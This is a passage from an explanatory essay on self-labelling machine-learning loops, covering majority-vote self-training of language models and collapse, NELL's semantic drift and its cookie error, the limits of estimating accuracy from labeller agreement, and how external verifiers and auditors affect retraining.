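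The corrections also extended to problems outside the training set. Of 66 hard test problems on which the original majority was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps of voting, about three times as many as would change through resampling alone.

This argument is limited because Wilson and colleagues compared directions only on problems where some sampled answers were right and some were wrong. They did so because true labels give no gradient when all the answers are wrong, but voting still trains the model on those problems. Including them left the average direction about the same but raised the size of the stray part of the update from 43 to 75 percent of the true-label update.

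Similar updates also didn't produce equally good models. On a standard set of 500 problems, 20 steps of majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers from 74.7 to 77.2 percent, while 20 steps with true labels raised it to 84.5 percent. The gap was much smaller for single answers, whose accuracy rose 24 points with majority-vote training and 26 with true labels. Majority-vote training mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting.

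The labels also have to come from the model's current votes. When the researchers relabelled the trained model's responses with the original model's majority answers, the labels were almost as accurate, but the update moved only 63 percent as far in the right direction as one from true labels. An update from current votes moved 98 percent as far.

### How many problems can end up with one answer

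The shared weights that let errors cancel out can also spread a single answer to every problem. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), Ding uses a simplified model to explain why this happens with large training sets and not small ones. Each of N problems has two possible answers, + and −. The model's preference on a problem is the sum of a part specific to that problem and a part common to all of them, such as a general tendency to answer +. On average, the preference changes at a rate proportional to

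(1/N) × the problem's own sharpening + λ² × the average sharpening across all problems

where λ is the strength of the common part. Sharpening is positive for problems that lean towards + and negative for those that lean towards −. If the two groups balance, the average is zero and each problem simply becomes more certain of its own answer.

In practice, sampling always leaves a small imbalance, which pushes every problem slightly the same way. Ding shows that this push grows as long as the problems are undecided, with a probability between about 21 and 79 percent for each answer, and shrinks once they are more certain than that. It is a race. Each problem gets only 1/N of the training, so with more problems they all take longer to make up their minds (so to speak), and the common push has longer to grow. It wins when N exceeds roughly

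ln(1/δ) / (λ² × G)

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance and G is larger when the model starts out less certain.

In one set of simulations, the initial majority answer had a probability of about 62 percent and was correct on 80 percent of problems. The critical number of problems was 536. Accuracy stayed near 80 percent with fewer problems than that, but with more it fell to 50 percent while the majority-vote reward approached its maximum. The critical number is close to He and colleagues' threshold only by coincidence, because it depends on the λ that Ding chose. Other values of λ gave critical numbers ranging from 60 to 5,750.

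Ding then trained small Transformers, the type of network language models use, to judge whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. For one network, none of six runs collapsed with 16 training problems, but all six collapsed with 512 or more. Ding tried several ways to prevent the collapse.

Ding removed the common part by building a network that had to reverse its answer whenever the two halves of the input changed places, which rules out a general preference for +. This network never collapsed in 168 runs. When Ding put a strong common preference back in, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.

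Rewarding the network for giving a balanced mix of answers did not keep it accurate. This reward resembles the penalty that Arazo and colleagues used to keep a network from putting too many images in one class. With a large enough reward, none of 24 runs ended with the network giving the same answer to most problems, but accuracy still fell to about 50 percent. The networks had learned some other rule that gave both answers equally often and was unrelated to the sums.

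In the simplified model, a confident start also prevents collapse. So does generalisation, where becoming more certain of one answer makes the network more certain of its existing answers to other problems. These protections were less reliable in the real networks. One network began so confident that the theory predicted almost no growth in the common push, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

Ding's best method for predicting collapse from the initial network was right for 71 percent of 154 combinations of network and training-set size. Always predicting collapse would have been right for 73 percent. The method was much better at ranking the runs by risk, but it underestimated the danger, predicting an average collapse probability of 46 percent when 71 percent of runs collapsed. One reason is that the strength of the connections between problems changes during training. Ding did not test any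 pretrained language models, so the theory is a plausible but still unconfirmed explanation of He and colleagues' result.

### What decides the direction

Wilson and colleagues' results and Ding's can be reconciled if errors mostly cancel out within each batch but still build up over hundreds of updates. Wilson and colleagues trained for only 52 updates (26 steps of two each), while Shafayat and colleagues' model began to decline only after 400 to 600. Over nine early steps, the errors from voting already pointed slightly in the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.03 between steps, compared with 0.001 for a random reward.

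A loop can entrench its errors on the items it labels while getting better at the task in general. He and colleagues' model, trained on 32 wrongly labelled problems, ended with no correct majority answers on those problems but improved on others. The apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues' run on 30 competition problems, where accuracy fell to zero, arises because Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on the training problems. Such a loop can help someone who wants a better model, but not someone who wants to use the labels.

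Comparisons between voting and true labels have a similar problem. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 7.5 to 22.1 percent with voting and to 62.7 percent with true labels. This gap is far larger than the one Shafayat and colleagues found, but these models trained on the test questions themselves, so the one with true labels could learn the 30 answers.

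Some of the things that decide whether a loop corrects its errors are visible without any true labels:

- How undecided the model is at the start. Undecided models are more easily drawn towards one common answer.
- How many problems it trains on. In He and colleagues' runs, 128 or fewer were safe and 512 or more were not, though the threshold probably differs between models.
- How long training continues. Most of the gains come early, and the same run can later lose them.

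Others depend on which labels are correct, so the loop cannot measure them itself:

- How often the starting model's preferred answers are right.
- Whether wrong labels have correctly labelled neighbours, and whether the training method makes neighbours agree.
- Whether the model's assumptions fit the classes that people care about, as opposed to some other division in the data.
- Whether the wrong labels have a common cause. Scattered errors can cancel out even when there are many of them, but a smaller number of errors that all follow one rule can turn the whole update in the wrong direction.

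## Collective errors: when every labeller agrees and all are wrong

Many systems use several labellers in the hope that one will be right where another is wrong. Co-training uses two classifiers, and a majority-vote reward uses dozens of answers from one model. Such systems accept a label when all or most labellers agree. This works well if the labellers' errors are scattered, but if the errors have a common cause, the labellers can all agree on the wrong answer.

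A collective error is a mistake that every labeller makes on the same item, in a system that treats their agreement as evidence of correctness. Suppose the company with the message sorter trains three classifiers to find complaints. If one of them labels a thank-you note a complaint and the other two don't, at least one is wrong, and the company can go with the majority or ask an employee. If all three label it a complaint, the company can't distinguish the note from a real complaint by their answers.

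### Three labellers that are each wrong 10 percent of the time

Suppose each of the three classifiers is wrong on 10 percent of messages. If their errors are independent, meaning that one classifier's mistake doesn't change the chance that the others are wrong, the chance that all three are wrong about a message is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that half of each classifier's errors come from a shared cause, such as a misleading word in the training data. This cause makes all three wrong together on 5 percent of messages. Their other errors are independent, so all three make one on the same message only about 0.01 percent of the time. All three are therefore wrong together about 50 times as often as before, although each classifier is just as accurate.

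| | Independent errors | Half of errors from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Each classifier is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| All three agree | 73% | 86% |
| All three are wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Share of unanimous labels that are wrong | 0.14% | 5.8% |

The classifiers agree more often when they share errors, so a company that chose between the two systems by their rates of agreement would pick the worse one. Adding classifiers wouldn't help much. Ten classifiers with independent errors would all be wrong on one message in ten billion, but with the shared cause they would still all be wrong on 5 percent of messages. In a self-labelling loop, the messages they all mislabel become training data for every classifier, so the error can become entrenched in all of them at once.

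Labellers can also start out different and grow more alike. In *CLS*, Yao, Shen and colleagues (2022) trained two image networks with the same design but different random starting weights. To reduce confirmation bias, each network labelled images for the other. The researchers warn that forcing the two to agree on everything could make them converge, so each network passes on only its most confident labels. This helps keep the networks different, but it doesn't filter out mistakes that both make confidently. Language models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes, so separate training doesn't guarantee independence.

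### NELL, a program that read the web

In January 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started the Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, a program that collected facts from web pages around the clock. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes a 67-day run. The researchers gave NELL 123 categories, such as cities and baked goods, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport. Each came with 10 to 15 examples, and NELL had to find more. NELL used the facts it accepted, which the researchers called "beliefs", as training data for the next round. It completed 66 rounds of this self-labelling loop.

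Four components proposed new facts, each using different evidence. One learned phrases that tend to surround members of a category, such as "mayor of X" for cities. Another searched web pages for lists and tables that contained known members. A third used the form of a name, since a phrase ending in "peak" is probably a mountain. The fourth learned rules for inferring new facts from old ones, for example that an athlete in the NBA plays basketball.

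Carlson and colleagues wanted NELL's components to make uncorrelated errors, because the chance of all of them making the same error is then the product of their separate error rates. NELL accepted a fact if one component gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several components proposed it with less confidence. More than half of its beliefs had support from more than one component. NELL also had rules about which categories were mutually exclusive, and rejected a new member of a category if it already belonged to a conflicting one. But unlike Yarowsky's loop, NELL never withdrew a belief it had accepted.

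After the run ended, several people judged a random sample of 100 new beliefs from each third of the run. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Rounds | New beliefs | Share of sample that was correct | Estimated number of wrong beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 32,700 |

With samples of 100, each percentage has a margin of error of 6 to 10 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the decline. Carlson and colleagues say it happened because NELL found the easiest facts first, so later ones required more accurate components, and because its mistakes led it to learn further mistakes. The overall figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

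The researchers also checked 14 categories and relations separately, and 11 of them were still at least 80 percent correct in the last third. But for card games, the share of NELL's beliefs that were correct fell from 40 to 20 to 0 percent. Casino spam had filled the category with phrases like "deposit casino bonuses free online list". The category was also growing faster, with 2,472 new members in the last third compared with 584 in the first. These samples had only 25 beliefs each, but they suggest that some categories went badly wrong while most stayed fairly accurate.

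### Cookies as baked goods

NELL correctly believed that cookies are baked goods. But web pages also use the word for the small files that websites store in a browser, as in "cookies are enabled in your browser". The phrase component therefore learned "X are enabled in" as a sign of a baked good, and proposed "persistent cookies", a type of browser file, as a baked good. The component that used the form of names gave a high probability to any phrase ending in "cookies". Two components now supported the same false claim, and NELL accepted it.

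This is a collective error in a system designed to avoid such errors. One component looked at the surrounding words and the other at the name itself, but both had learned what their evidence meant from the same correct belief, so their errors were not independent. The rule about exclusive categories didn't help, presumably because NELL had not yet put "persistent cookies" in any category that excludes baked goods.

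Researchers call this process semantic drift. Wrong members of a category lead the system to wrong clues, which lead it to more wrong members. *Never Ending Language Learning* (Mitchell, 2014) illustrates this with a program learning the names of cities. From examples such as Paris and Seattle, the program learns the phrase "live in X". Because people also write about living in denial, it adds "denial" to its list of cities. From "denial" it learns the phrase "traits such as X", which leads it to add "anxiety" and "selfishness".

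NELL also classified "Internet cookies" as baked goods. Tom Mitchell, who led the project, said the error "started this whole avalanche of mistakes", as quoted in Engadget's *NELL machine learning system could easily beat you at Trivial Pursuit* (2010). People write about deleting both their Internet cookies and their files, so NELL classified computer files as baked goods too.

Carlson and colleagues had planned for people to spend 10 to 15 minutes a day supervising NELL. In the 67-day run, people only approved or rejected the rules that the fourth component learned, which took a few minutes per batch. They approved 92 percent. Reviewing these rules could not have stopped the cookie error, which came from two other components. Carlson and colleagues suggest also showing people the phrases that NELL learns. A person could reject "X are enabled in" within seconds, which would remove the source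 of many wrong beliefs.

Later that year, after noticing that a few categories were less accurate than the rest, the researchers began to spend a few minutes every two weeks looking for errors and correcting them, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL*, an article from autumn 2010. That was much less than the planned 10 to 15 minutes a day. By October NELL had nearly 440,000 beliefs, and the project put their accuracy at 87 percent, though this figure may not be comparable with the earlier samples.

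Later versions of NELL could withdraw beliefs. Over the first 802 rounds, people marked beliefs as wrong 85,088 times, or about 1,467 times a month. Project members did most of this in the first two years, and visitors to NELL's website did most of it later. Carnegie Mellon University's *Never-Ending Learning for Deep Understanding of Natural Language* (2017) reports that NELL's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when correct beliefs rank above incorrect ones, rose from 0.30 to 0.55. The score covered the 1,000 highest-confidence beliefs in each of 31 categories and relations, so it can't be compared directly with the 57 percent from 2010.

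It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from human corrections. The researchers also added new components and more web pages, and they didn't run a copy of NELL without corrections for comparison. Accuracy kept rising over the years even as corrections became less frequent, so corrections were probably not the only cause. Some systematic errors remained. NELL came to label almost any phrase ending in "layer", including "cloud layer", as a position on a sports team, and it had no easy way to detect that most of these labels were wrong.

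### Why agreement alone cannot reveal a shared error

There is a general argument that no program, however clever, can reliably find errors like the cookie error just by studying NELL's beliefs and the agreement between its components.

Suppose 300 of the company's customers write "Great job with my delivery, as always", and all three classifiers label these messages as not complaints. The labels are correct if the customers are pleased, but all 300 are wrong if the customers are being sarcastic about late deliveries.

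1. A rule for checking the labels has only the messages and the machine-made labels to work with. It may also use confidence scores and rates of agreement, but the classifiers produced these from the same messages.
2. All of this information is the same in both worlds, and only the true labels differ.
3. A rule that receives the same information gives the same verdict. (If the rule involves chance, it gives each verdict with the same probability.)
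4. The verdict is therefore wrong in at least one of the worlds. If the rule accepts the labels, it misses 300 errors in the sarcastic world, and if it rejects them, it raises a false alarm in the other.

A more sophisticated rule has the same problem, because the third step holds for every rule. The employee's 100 hand-made labels would be a different kind of information. If some of them were for messages like these, they could differ between the two worlds, and a rule that used them could give different verdicts. The company would then be comparing the machine's labels with a person's instead of looking for agreement among machines.

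A mathematics problem can't have different answers in two worlds, but the second step still holds if we compare two problems instead. If all 64 samples agree on the right answer to one problem and on a wrong answer to the other, the counts are identical, so a rule that only counts votes can't distinguish the two cases. Wang and colleagues' failed run on competition problems is a real example of this, since agreement rose there just as it does in successful runs. A program that reads the problem could in principle work out the answer and check the vote against it, but then it is solving the problem itself and may make the same mistake as the other solvers.

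Agreement can still be useful evidence. If the company knows that few of its customers are sarcastic, the first world is more likely and the labels are probably right. But the company has to learn that from something other than the labels. Mitchell writes that learning programs in general "can measure internal consistency, but not correctness".

### What disagreement can prove

Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If two classifiers give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the share of items on which they disagree. If they disagree on 18 percent of messages, at least one of them has an error rate of 9 percent or more. Both error rates can still be high when the classifiers rarely disagree, because they can be wrong on the same items.

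In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) works out what we can infer from labels alone. Suppose a classifier sorts ten items and answers "a" four times and "b" six times. Between zero and four of the "a" answers could be right, and between zero and six of the "b" answers, so there are 35 possible results, including a perfect score and a score of zero. If a second classifier gives the same ten answers, both could still be entirely right or entirely wrong.

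When two labellers disagree, their answers can rule out some results. In Corrada-Emmanuel's example, two graders compared 25 pairs of answers written by language models. One grader was a group of researchers voting as a group, and the other was GPT-4. For each pair, each grader decided whether the first answer was better, the second was better, or they were tied.

| Grader | First is better | Second is better | Tie |
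|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

Whatever the right answers are, at least one of the two graders must have got about 46 percent or less right in at least one of the three groups. If the company had required, say, 50 percent in each group, the totals would prove that at least one grader had failed, but not which one or in which group. (Compared with the judgements of human experts, GPT-4 was right on only about 14 percent of the ties.) Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* that an alarm based on this logic gives no false positives. But it will miss many failures, and two graders that always agree will never set it off.

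### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Statisticians have estimated error rates without true answers for decades, which seems to contradict the argument about the two worlds. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, did this for patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the true answer. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) describes the same approach for classifiers. The method estimates each item's true label from the classifiers' answers, uses these labels to estimate how often each classifier makes each kind of mistake, and repeats both steps. It assumes that the classifiers are independent of each other.

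Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, show more directly how such estimates work. Two of the authors had invented co-training. Two yes-or-no labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

agreement rate = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2 × e₁₂

where e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and e₁₂ is the share of items on which both are wrong. The agreement rate is easy to measure without true labels, but the three error rates are unknown. If the errors are independent, e₁₂ is simply e₁ × e₂. Three labellers form three pairs, so there are three equations for three unknown error rates, and we can solve them.

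In the earlier example with independent errors, each pair of classifiers agrees on 82 percent of messages. Solving the equations gives an error rate of either 10 percent or 90 percent. Both answers fit because replacing every error rate e with 1 − e leaves the agreement rates unchanged. To choose between them, Platanios and colleagues assume that every labeller is better than chance. This assumption is usually reasonable, but it concerns the true labels and doesn't come from the agreement rates.

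The assumption of independence matters more. When half of the errors have a shared cause, each pair agrees on 90.5 percent of messages. The same equations then give an error rate of 5 percent, although the true rate is still 10 percent. The method misses all the shared errors because it treats the extra agreement as a sign of accuracy.

Platanios and colleagues knew that errors are rarely independent, so they also developed a method that doesn't assume independence. Without that assumption, there are more unknowns than equations. N labellers have 2^N − 1 error rates, counting the joint error rate of every possible group, but only 2^N − N − 1 agreement rates. Three labellers give seven unknowns and four equations, with infinitely many solutions. The researchers choose the solution in which the errors are as close to independent as possible. They note that one could instead choose the solution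 with the lowest error rates, which would be the most optimistic estimate. The same agreement rates can therefore give different estimates, depending on what the researchers assume.

The method did well on real data. The researchers tested it on four classifiers similar to NELL's components, in 15 categories with about 20,000 labelled phrases each. The estimated error rates differed from the true ones by an average of 0.49 percentage points. When the researchers assumed full independence and used three of the classifiers, the average difference was 2.82 points, and some of the estimated error rates were impossible. In a second test, classifiers used brain scans to work out which of two story passages a person was reading. The average difference was 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 points with four.

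These results show that agreement can be a good guide to accuracy, at least when the errors don't all have the same cause. If only some of the labellers share errors, the pairs that share them agree more often than the others, and the method can detect the difference. But a cause that affects every labeller equally raises all the agreement rates together, just as higher accuracy would. In the three-classifier example, independent error rates of 5 percent would produce exactly the same agreement rates, so even the method that allows for dependence would return 5 percent.

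Platanios and colleagues also needed the true labels to find out how well the method worked. With those labels, they found that two classifiers were, on average, wrong about the same phrase roughly nine times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, even though NELL's designers had worked hard to avoid this.

*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) applies a similar relation to a model and a group of checkers. If there is only one checker, the model's accuracy is

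agreement rate + the checker's error rate − 2 × the share of items on which both are wrong

The agreement rate therefore equals the model's accuracy when exactly half of the checker's errors fall on items that the model also gets wrong. In the paper's example, the model and the checker each get two of four items right, and they agree on two. The 50 percent agreement rate matches the model's accuracy, even though the checker is no better than a coin toss. A checker that always gave the same answers as the model would have a 100 percent agreement rate, however accurate the model was.

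Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests for a disease that no test detects perfectly. Early methods assumed that the tests' errors were independent among patients with the same true condition. But tests may make the same errors because they measure the same substance in the blood, or because they all miss mild cases. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* reports simulations in which wrongly assuming independence gave biased estimates of accuracy. These estimates were still much better than those obtained by treating one imperfect test as the truth.

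Newer methods allow for shared errors, but researchers have to know which tests share them. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends deciding this in advance, ideally from knowledge of how the tests work. A researcher who knows that two tests measure the same substance, for example, has a reason to discount their agreement before seeing any results.

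## What makes a check external, and what an ultimate auditor would be

Any rule would need information that differed between the two worlds to judge the 300 delivery messages correctly in both. An external check tests labels using information not derived from the loop being tested.

Whether a check is external depends on where its information comes from, not on who does the checking. An employee who approves labels by looking at the classifier's confidence scores is doing an internal check, while a program that looks up whether each customer later asked for a refund is doing an external one. In doubtful cases, a check is internal if its result would have been the same had the true labels been different but the model and all its outputs stayed the same.

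*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) makes a similar distinction for machine-made training data in general. Without a lasting external signal, a model's errors tend to reinforce themselves. But models that write mathematical proofs have trained successfully on their own output when Lean, a proof-checking program, verified it.

### Five hard cases

A second copy of the model is not an external check, even if the company calls it a reviewer. It may catch careless slips, but it shares any errors the model has learned. However, its instructions can include information from outside the loop, such as an employee's note that "as always" is often sarcastic.

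Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself, which has not trained on the later pseudo-labels, shows which labels have changed. This can flag a possible problem, but it is not an external check, because the earlier version learned from the same 100 hand-labelled messages and the comparison doesn't show whether the later version has corrected a mistake or made a new one.

Suppose the employee labels another 200 messages and the company keeps them out of training. This held-out set is an external check because its labels come from the employee's reading. It becomes less external each time the company uses it to choose a threshold or pick the best of several runs, since those choices start to fit these particular messages. The original 100 messages also contain outside information, but the classifier has already fitted them, so its score on them is weak evidence about its other labels.

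When a person sees the model's answer first, their check may or may not be external. If the employee reads the message and forms a judgement, the check is external. If the employee just accepts the suggestion, as people sometimes do, the model's own label is recorded as the employee's. The company's records would look the same in both cases.

A proof checker tests every step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic. It is external because those rules don't come from the loop, even though it makes no new observations of the world. A model may be equally confident in a valid proof and in one with a gap, but the checker will accept only the valid one. However, a check can be external for one question and not test another at all. If the model also translated the original problem into formal language, the checker can't determine whether the translation is faithful.

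### Who checks the auditor?

External checks can be wrong too. The company could have a supervisor review the employee's labels and a manager review the supervisor's reviews, but then someone would have to check the manager. Each extra level helps only if its errors differ from those of the levels below, and the company will eventually run out of reviewers.

The ultimate auditor of a system is the last external check on it. People or programs act on its verdict, and nothing further in the system reviews it. This is not an established technical term. Researchers more often say "oracle" or "ground truth", but those words suggest that the last check is right, while "ultimate" here only means last. Even a careless employee is an ultimate auditor if nobody reviews their labels. The original message sorter has no ultimate auditor, because it selects the labels it trains on using only its own confidence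 threshold.

One of the two ways to stop the regress is to find an auditor that cannot err on the question. This is possible when the auditor's verdict determines the right answer. If the company defines a complaint as whatever its head of customer service treats as one, the head may be inconsistent but can't be mistaken. A proof checker comes close when checking whether a proof follows the rules, though its software may have bugs. But whether a customer was being sarcastic doesn't depend on anyone's verdict, and most questions of that kind have no infallible auditor.

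The other way is to accept a final auditor that can make mistakes. Some of its mistakes will get through, so it matters how they affect a system that keeps training on them.

### Generate, verify, retrain

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked this out for a simple kind of model. The process has four steps.

1. Fit a model to a small set of real data.
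2. Generate many new items from the model.
3. Have a verifier accept or reject each item.
4. Fit the model again, using only the accepted items, and return to step 2.

The model in their theory is a linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of an item's features. The verifier has its own idea of the right weights, called its centre, and accepts an item if

|generated value − value predicted from the verifier's centre| ≤ tolerance

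The verifier returns only yes or no, and its centre and tolerance are hidden. Its bias is the distance between its centre and the true weights.

Checking of this kind reduces variance but can add bias. A model fitted to a few real items has high variance, meaning that a different small sample would have given a noticeably different estimate. Rejecting items far from the verifier's centre reduces this variance by pulling all the possible estimates towards that centre. If the centre differs from the true value, this also biases the estimates.

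In the simplest case, the model estimates a single average from n₀ real measurements. Its expected squared error starts at 1/n₀, in units of the variance of one measurement. After one round with plenty of generated data, it is roughly

m₁² + (m₂² + m₁ × m₃) / n₀

Here m₁ is the shift that the verifier introduces, m₂ is the share of the generated items' variance that remains after checking, and m₃ measures how lopsided the accepted items are. If the verifier's centre is exactly right, m₁ and m₃ are zero. If it also accepts everything within one standard deviation, m₂ is about 0.29, so one round cuts the expected squared error to about 8 percent of its original value. If the centre is wrong, the m₁² term remains however much data the model generates.

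### A biased verifier on a number line

Suppose the company wants to estimate its average delivery time. The true average is 10 hours, and individual deliveries have a standard deviation of 2 hours. A manager checks the generated delivery times and accepts those between 7.5 and 11.5 hours. The midpoint of that range, the verifier's centre, is 9.5 hours, which is half an hour too low.

The model first estimates 13 hours from a handful of real deliveries. It generates times scattered around 13, and the manager rejects about 78 percent of them. The accepted ones average 10.39 hours, which becomes the new estimate. The table continues the calculation and repeats it for a model that starts at 10.2 hours, assuming each round generates enough times that chance doesn't matter.

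| Round | Estimate, starting at 13 | Error | Estimate, starting at 10.2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.00 | 3.00 | 10.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 10.39 | 0.39 | 9.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 9.76 | 0.24 | 9.56 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 9.57 | 0.43 | 9.52 | 0.48 |
| Long run | 9.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 0.50 |

The same manager greatly improves the poor model and makes the good one worse. Of the rounds shown, the poor model is most accurate after the second, then gets worse too. The share of generated times that the manager accepts rises throughout, from 22 to 68 percent for the model that starts at 13, so the company would see what looks like steady progress.

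Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the verifier's centre, provided the number of accepted items keeps growing each round. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the value the estimate converges to. The influence of the original real data fades with each round. Without a verifier, the average of the generated items is the old estimate plus chance error, so nothing pulls the model towards any particular value.

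A verifier that catches errors in only one direction is worse. If the manager rejects delivery times above 11.5 hours but accepts any time below that, every round removes only slow deliveries. According to the theory, the estimate eventually falls below any given number, including zero.

*Grounded Scaling* (2026) similarly concludes that, in language models, verifiers "relocate" collapse more than they eliminate it, because the training data end up reflecting the verifiers' own preferences. The advantage is that people can measure how far a verifier is from the truth, for example by testing it on held-out cases designed to fool it.

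### Tests on images and news summaries

Yi and colleagues simulated the regression model for 60 rounds with a biased verifier, and the estimate did converge to the verifier's centre instead of the true weights. They then tried two kinds of neural network, to which no such theorem applies.

Researchers trained one network to generate handwritten digits, using only 500 images from MNIST. A second network, the verifier, had learned to distinguish real digits from generated ones. In each of 40 rounds, the researchers kept the 10 percent of generated images of each digit that the verifier rated most realistic. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when generated images are more like real ones. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the best score was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. Without a verifier, the images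 deteriorated badly. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, quality stopped improving early or even declined.

The generator saw no more than 500 real images and still improved a lot, but the system as a whole used all 60,000. The verifier's verdicts passed on to the generator some of what the verifier had learned from those images.

The second test trained SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, to summarise news articles, starting with an eighth of the human-written summaries in the training set. In each round, the model summarised all the training articles, and the researchers kept for retraining the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Over 15 rounds, the summaries improved and then levelled off, while unchecked retraining produced no real gain. The verifier could compare every summary with a human-written one, so the experiment shows that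 a good check helps, but not whether a biased one would mislead the model.

### How good the verifier has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied a single round of checking and found a sharp threshold. In their theory, a model assigns items to two equally common classes and gets a share p of the labels wrong. A verifier accepts each correct label with probability φ and each wrong one with probability ψ. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones among those accepted if

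(1 − p) × φ > p × ψ

which is the same as saying that p is below

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data, a linear classifier trained on the accepted labels matches the best possible classifier if p is below p*, but learns the exact opposite of the right answers if p is above p*.

Suppose 60 out of 100 labels are wrong and the verifier accepts 90 percent of the correct ones. If it also accepts half of the wrong ones, 36 correct and 30 wrong labels remain, and training succeeds. If it accepts 70 percent of the wrong ones, the 42 wrong labels that remain outnumber the 36 correct ones, and training fails. The share of wrong labels above which training fails, p*, is 0.5 with no verifier and 1 with a perfect one.

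This seems more optimistic than the number line result, where a slightly biased verifier never leads to the truth. In the two-class theory, correct labels only need to outnumber wrong ones, so a verifier can make many mistakes without affecting the outcome. On the number line, the outcome depends on an average, and the verifier's mistakes all push it the same way.

Feng and colleagues also tested a Transformer that computes eigenvalues, a set of numbers that describe a matrix, and found that it could produce many right answers that it could not pick out by itself. Its single best answer was within 1 percent of the correct one for 20.2 percent of matrices. When it proposed 50 answers for each matrix, at least one was correct for 60.4 percent of matrices, but the one it ranked most probable was correct for only 19.2 percent.

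A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the original, which had trained on only 200,000 correct ones. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model began to beat the original at a p* of about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that accepts every correct answer and about 54 percent of the wrong ones.

A more capable model is not necessarily a better verifier. In another experiment, Llama-2 wrote news summaries, and the researchers compared ways of selecting which ones to train on. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2 but selected no better than chance. Llama-2's selection of its own summaries worked better, and the model retrained on that selection beat the original. Feng and colleagues explain that the gain came partly from new articles, because Llama-2 was choosing from a larger pool than it had first trained on. The result therefore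 doesn't make self-selection an external check.

### Why an error-free check may not help

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a verifier that knows the correct value for each item and accepts a generated value only if it is within a distance δ of the correct one. Even with this verifier, checking substantially improves a linear regression only under some conditions.

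Suppose the company's model is accurate for city deliveries but 3 hours too high for rural ones, and the verifier accepts any time within 1 hour of the truth. If the model generates almost the same time for every rural delivery, the verifier rejects all of those times and accepts only the city ones, which the model already gets right, so retraining teaches it almost nothing. If the generated times vary more, some of the rural ones will be correct by luck, pass the check, and teach the model to lower its rural estimates.

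The random variation in the generated values therefore has to be large compared with δ. When it is, and enough varied items pass the check, the part of the squared error that the model inherits from its first training shrinks roughly in proportion to

(δ / size of the random variation)⁴

The inherited error stays about the same size when the variation is smaller than δ and δ is smaller than the model's typical error. Too much variation also does harm, because it adds noise and leaves fewer accepted items. A stricter check isn't always better, especially if retraining updates only some of the model's weights.

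Sheen and Zhou tested this on a model that predicts how similar people would judge two sentences to be, on a scale from 0 to 5. The model first trained on 2,048 human scores. It then generated 32,000 scores with added noise, and the researchers accepted those close enough to the human score. Averaged over 40 runs, an intermediate threshold and amount of noise worked best. When they fixed the number of accepted items at 3,048, a tight threshold did best, which suggests that strict checking had hurt mainly because it left too little data. Human similarity scores are themselves noisy, so this verifier was not quite error-free.

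Yi and colleagues' theory avoids the rural-delivery problem by keeping the same number of accepted items in every direction of the data. Similarly, selecting the best images of each digit separately in their experiment prevented the digits that were easiest to generate from dominating.

### Five conditions for a useful check

An external check can still do little good. Five conditions matter for any auditor, whether a person, a measurement or another AI system.

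The first is independent errors, meaning that the check should not tend to be wrong on the same items as the loop. Suppose a model mislabels 30 out of 100 messages, and a verifier with a 20 percent error rate accepts a label only if it would have given the same one. If their errors are independent, the verifier accepts 56 correct labels and 6 wrong ones, so about 10 percent of the accepted labels are wrong. If the verifier errs only on messages that the model also gets wrong, it accepts 70 correct labels and 20 wrong ones, so about 22 percent are wrong. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) make this precise for linear classifiers in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*. The result depends on how closely the model and the verifier each agree with the truth, and how closely they agree with each other.

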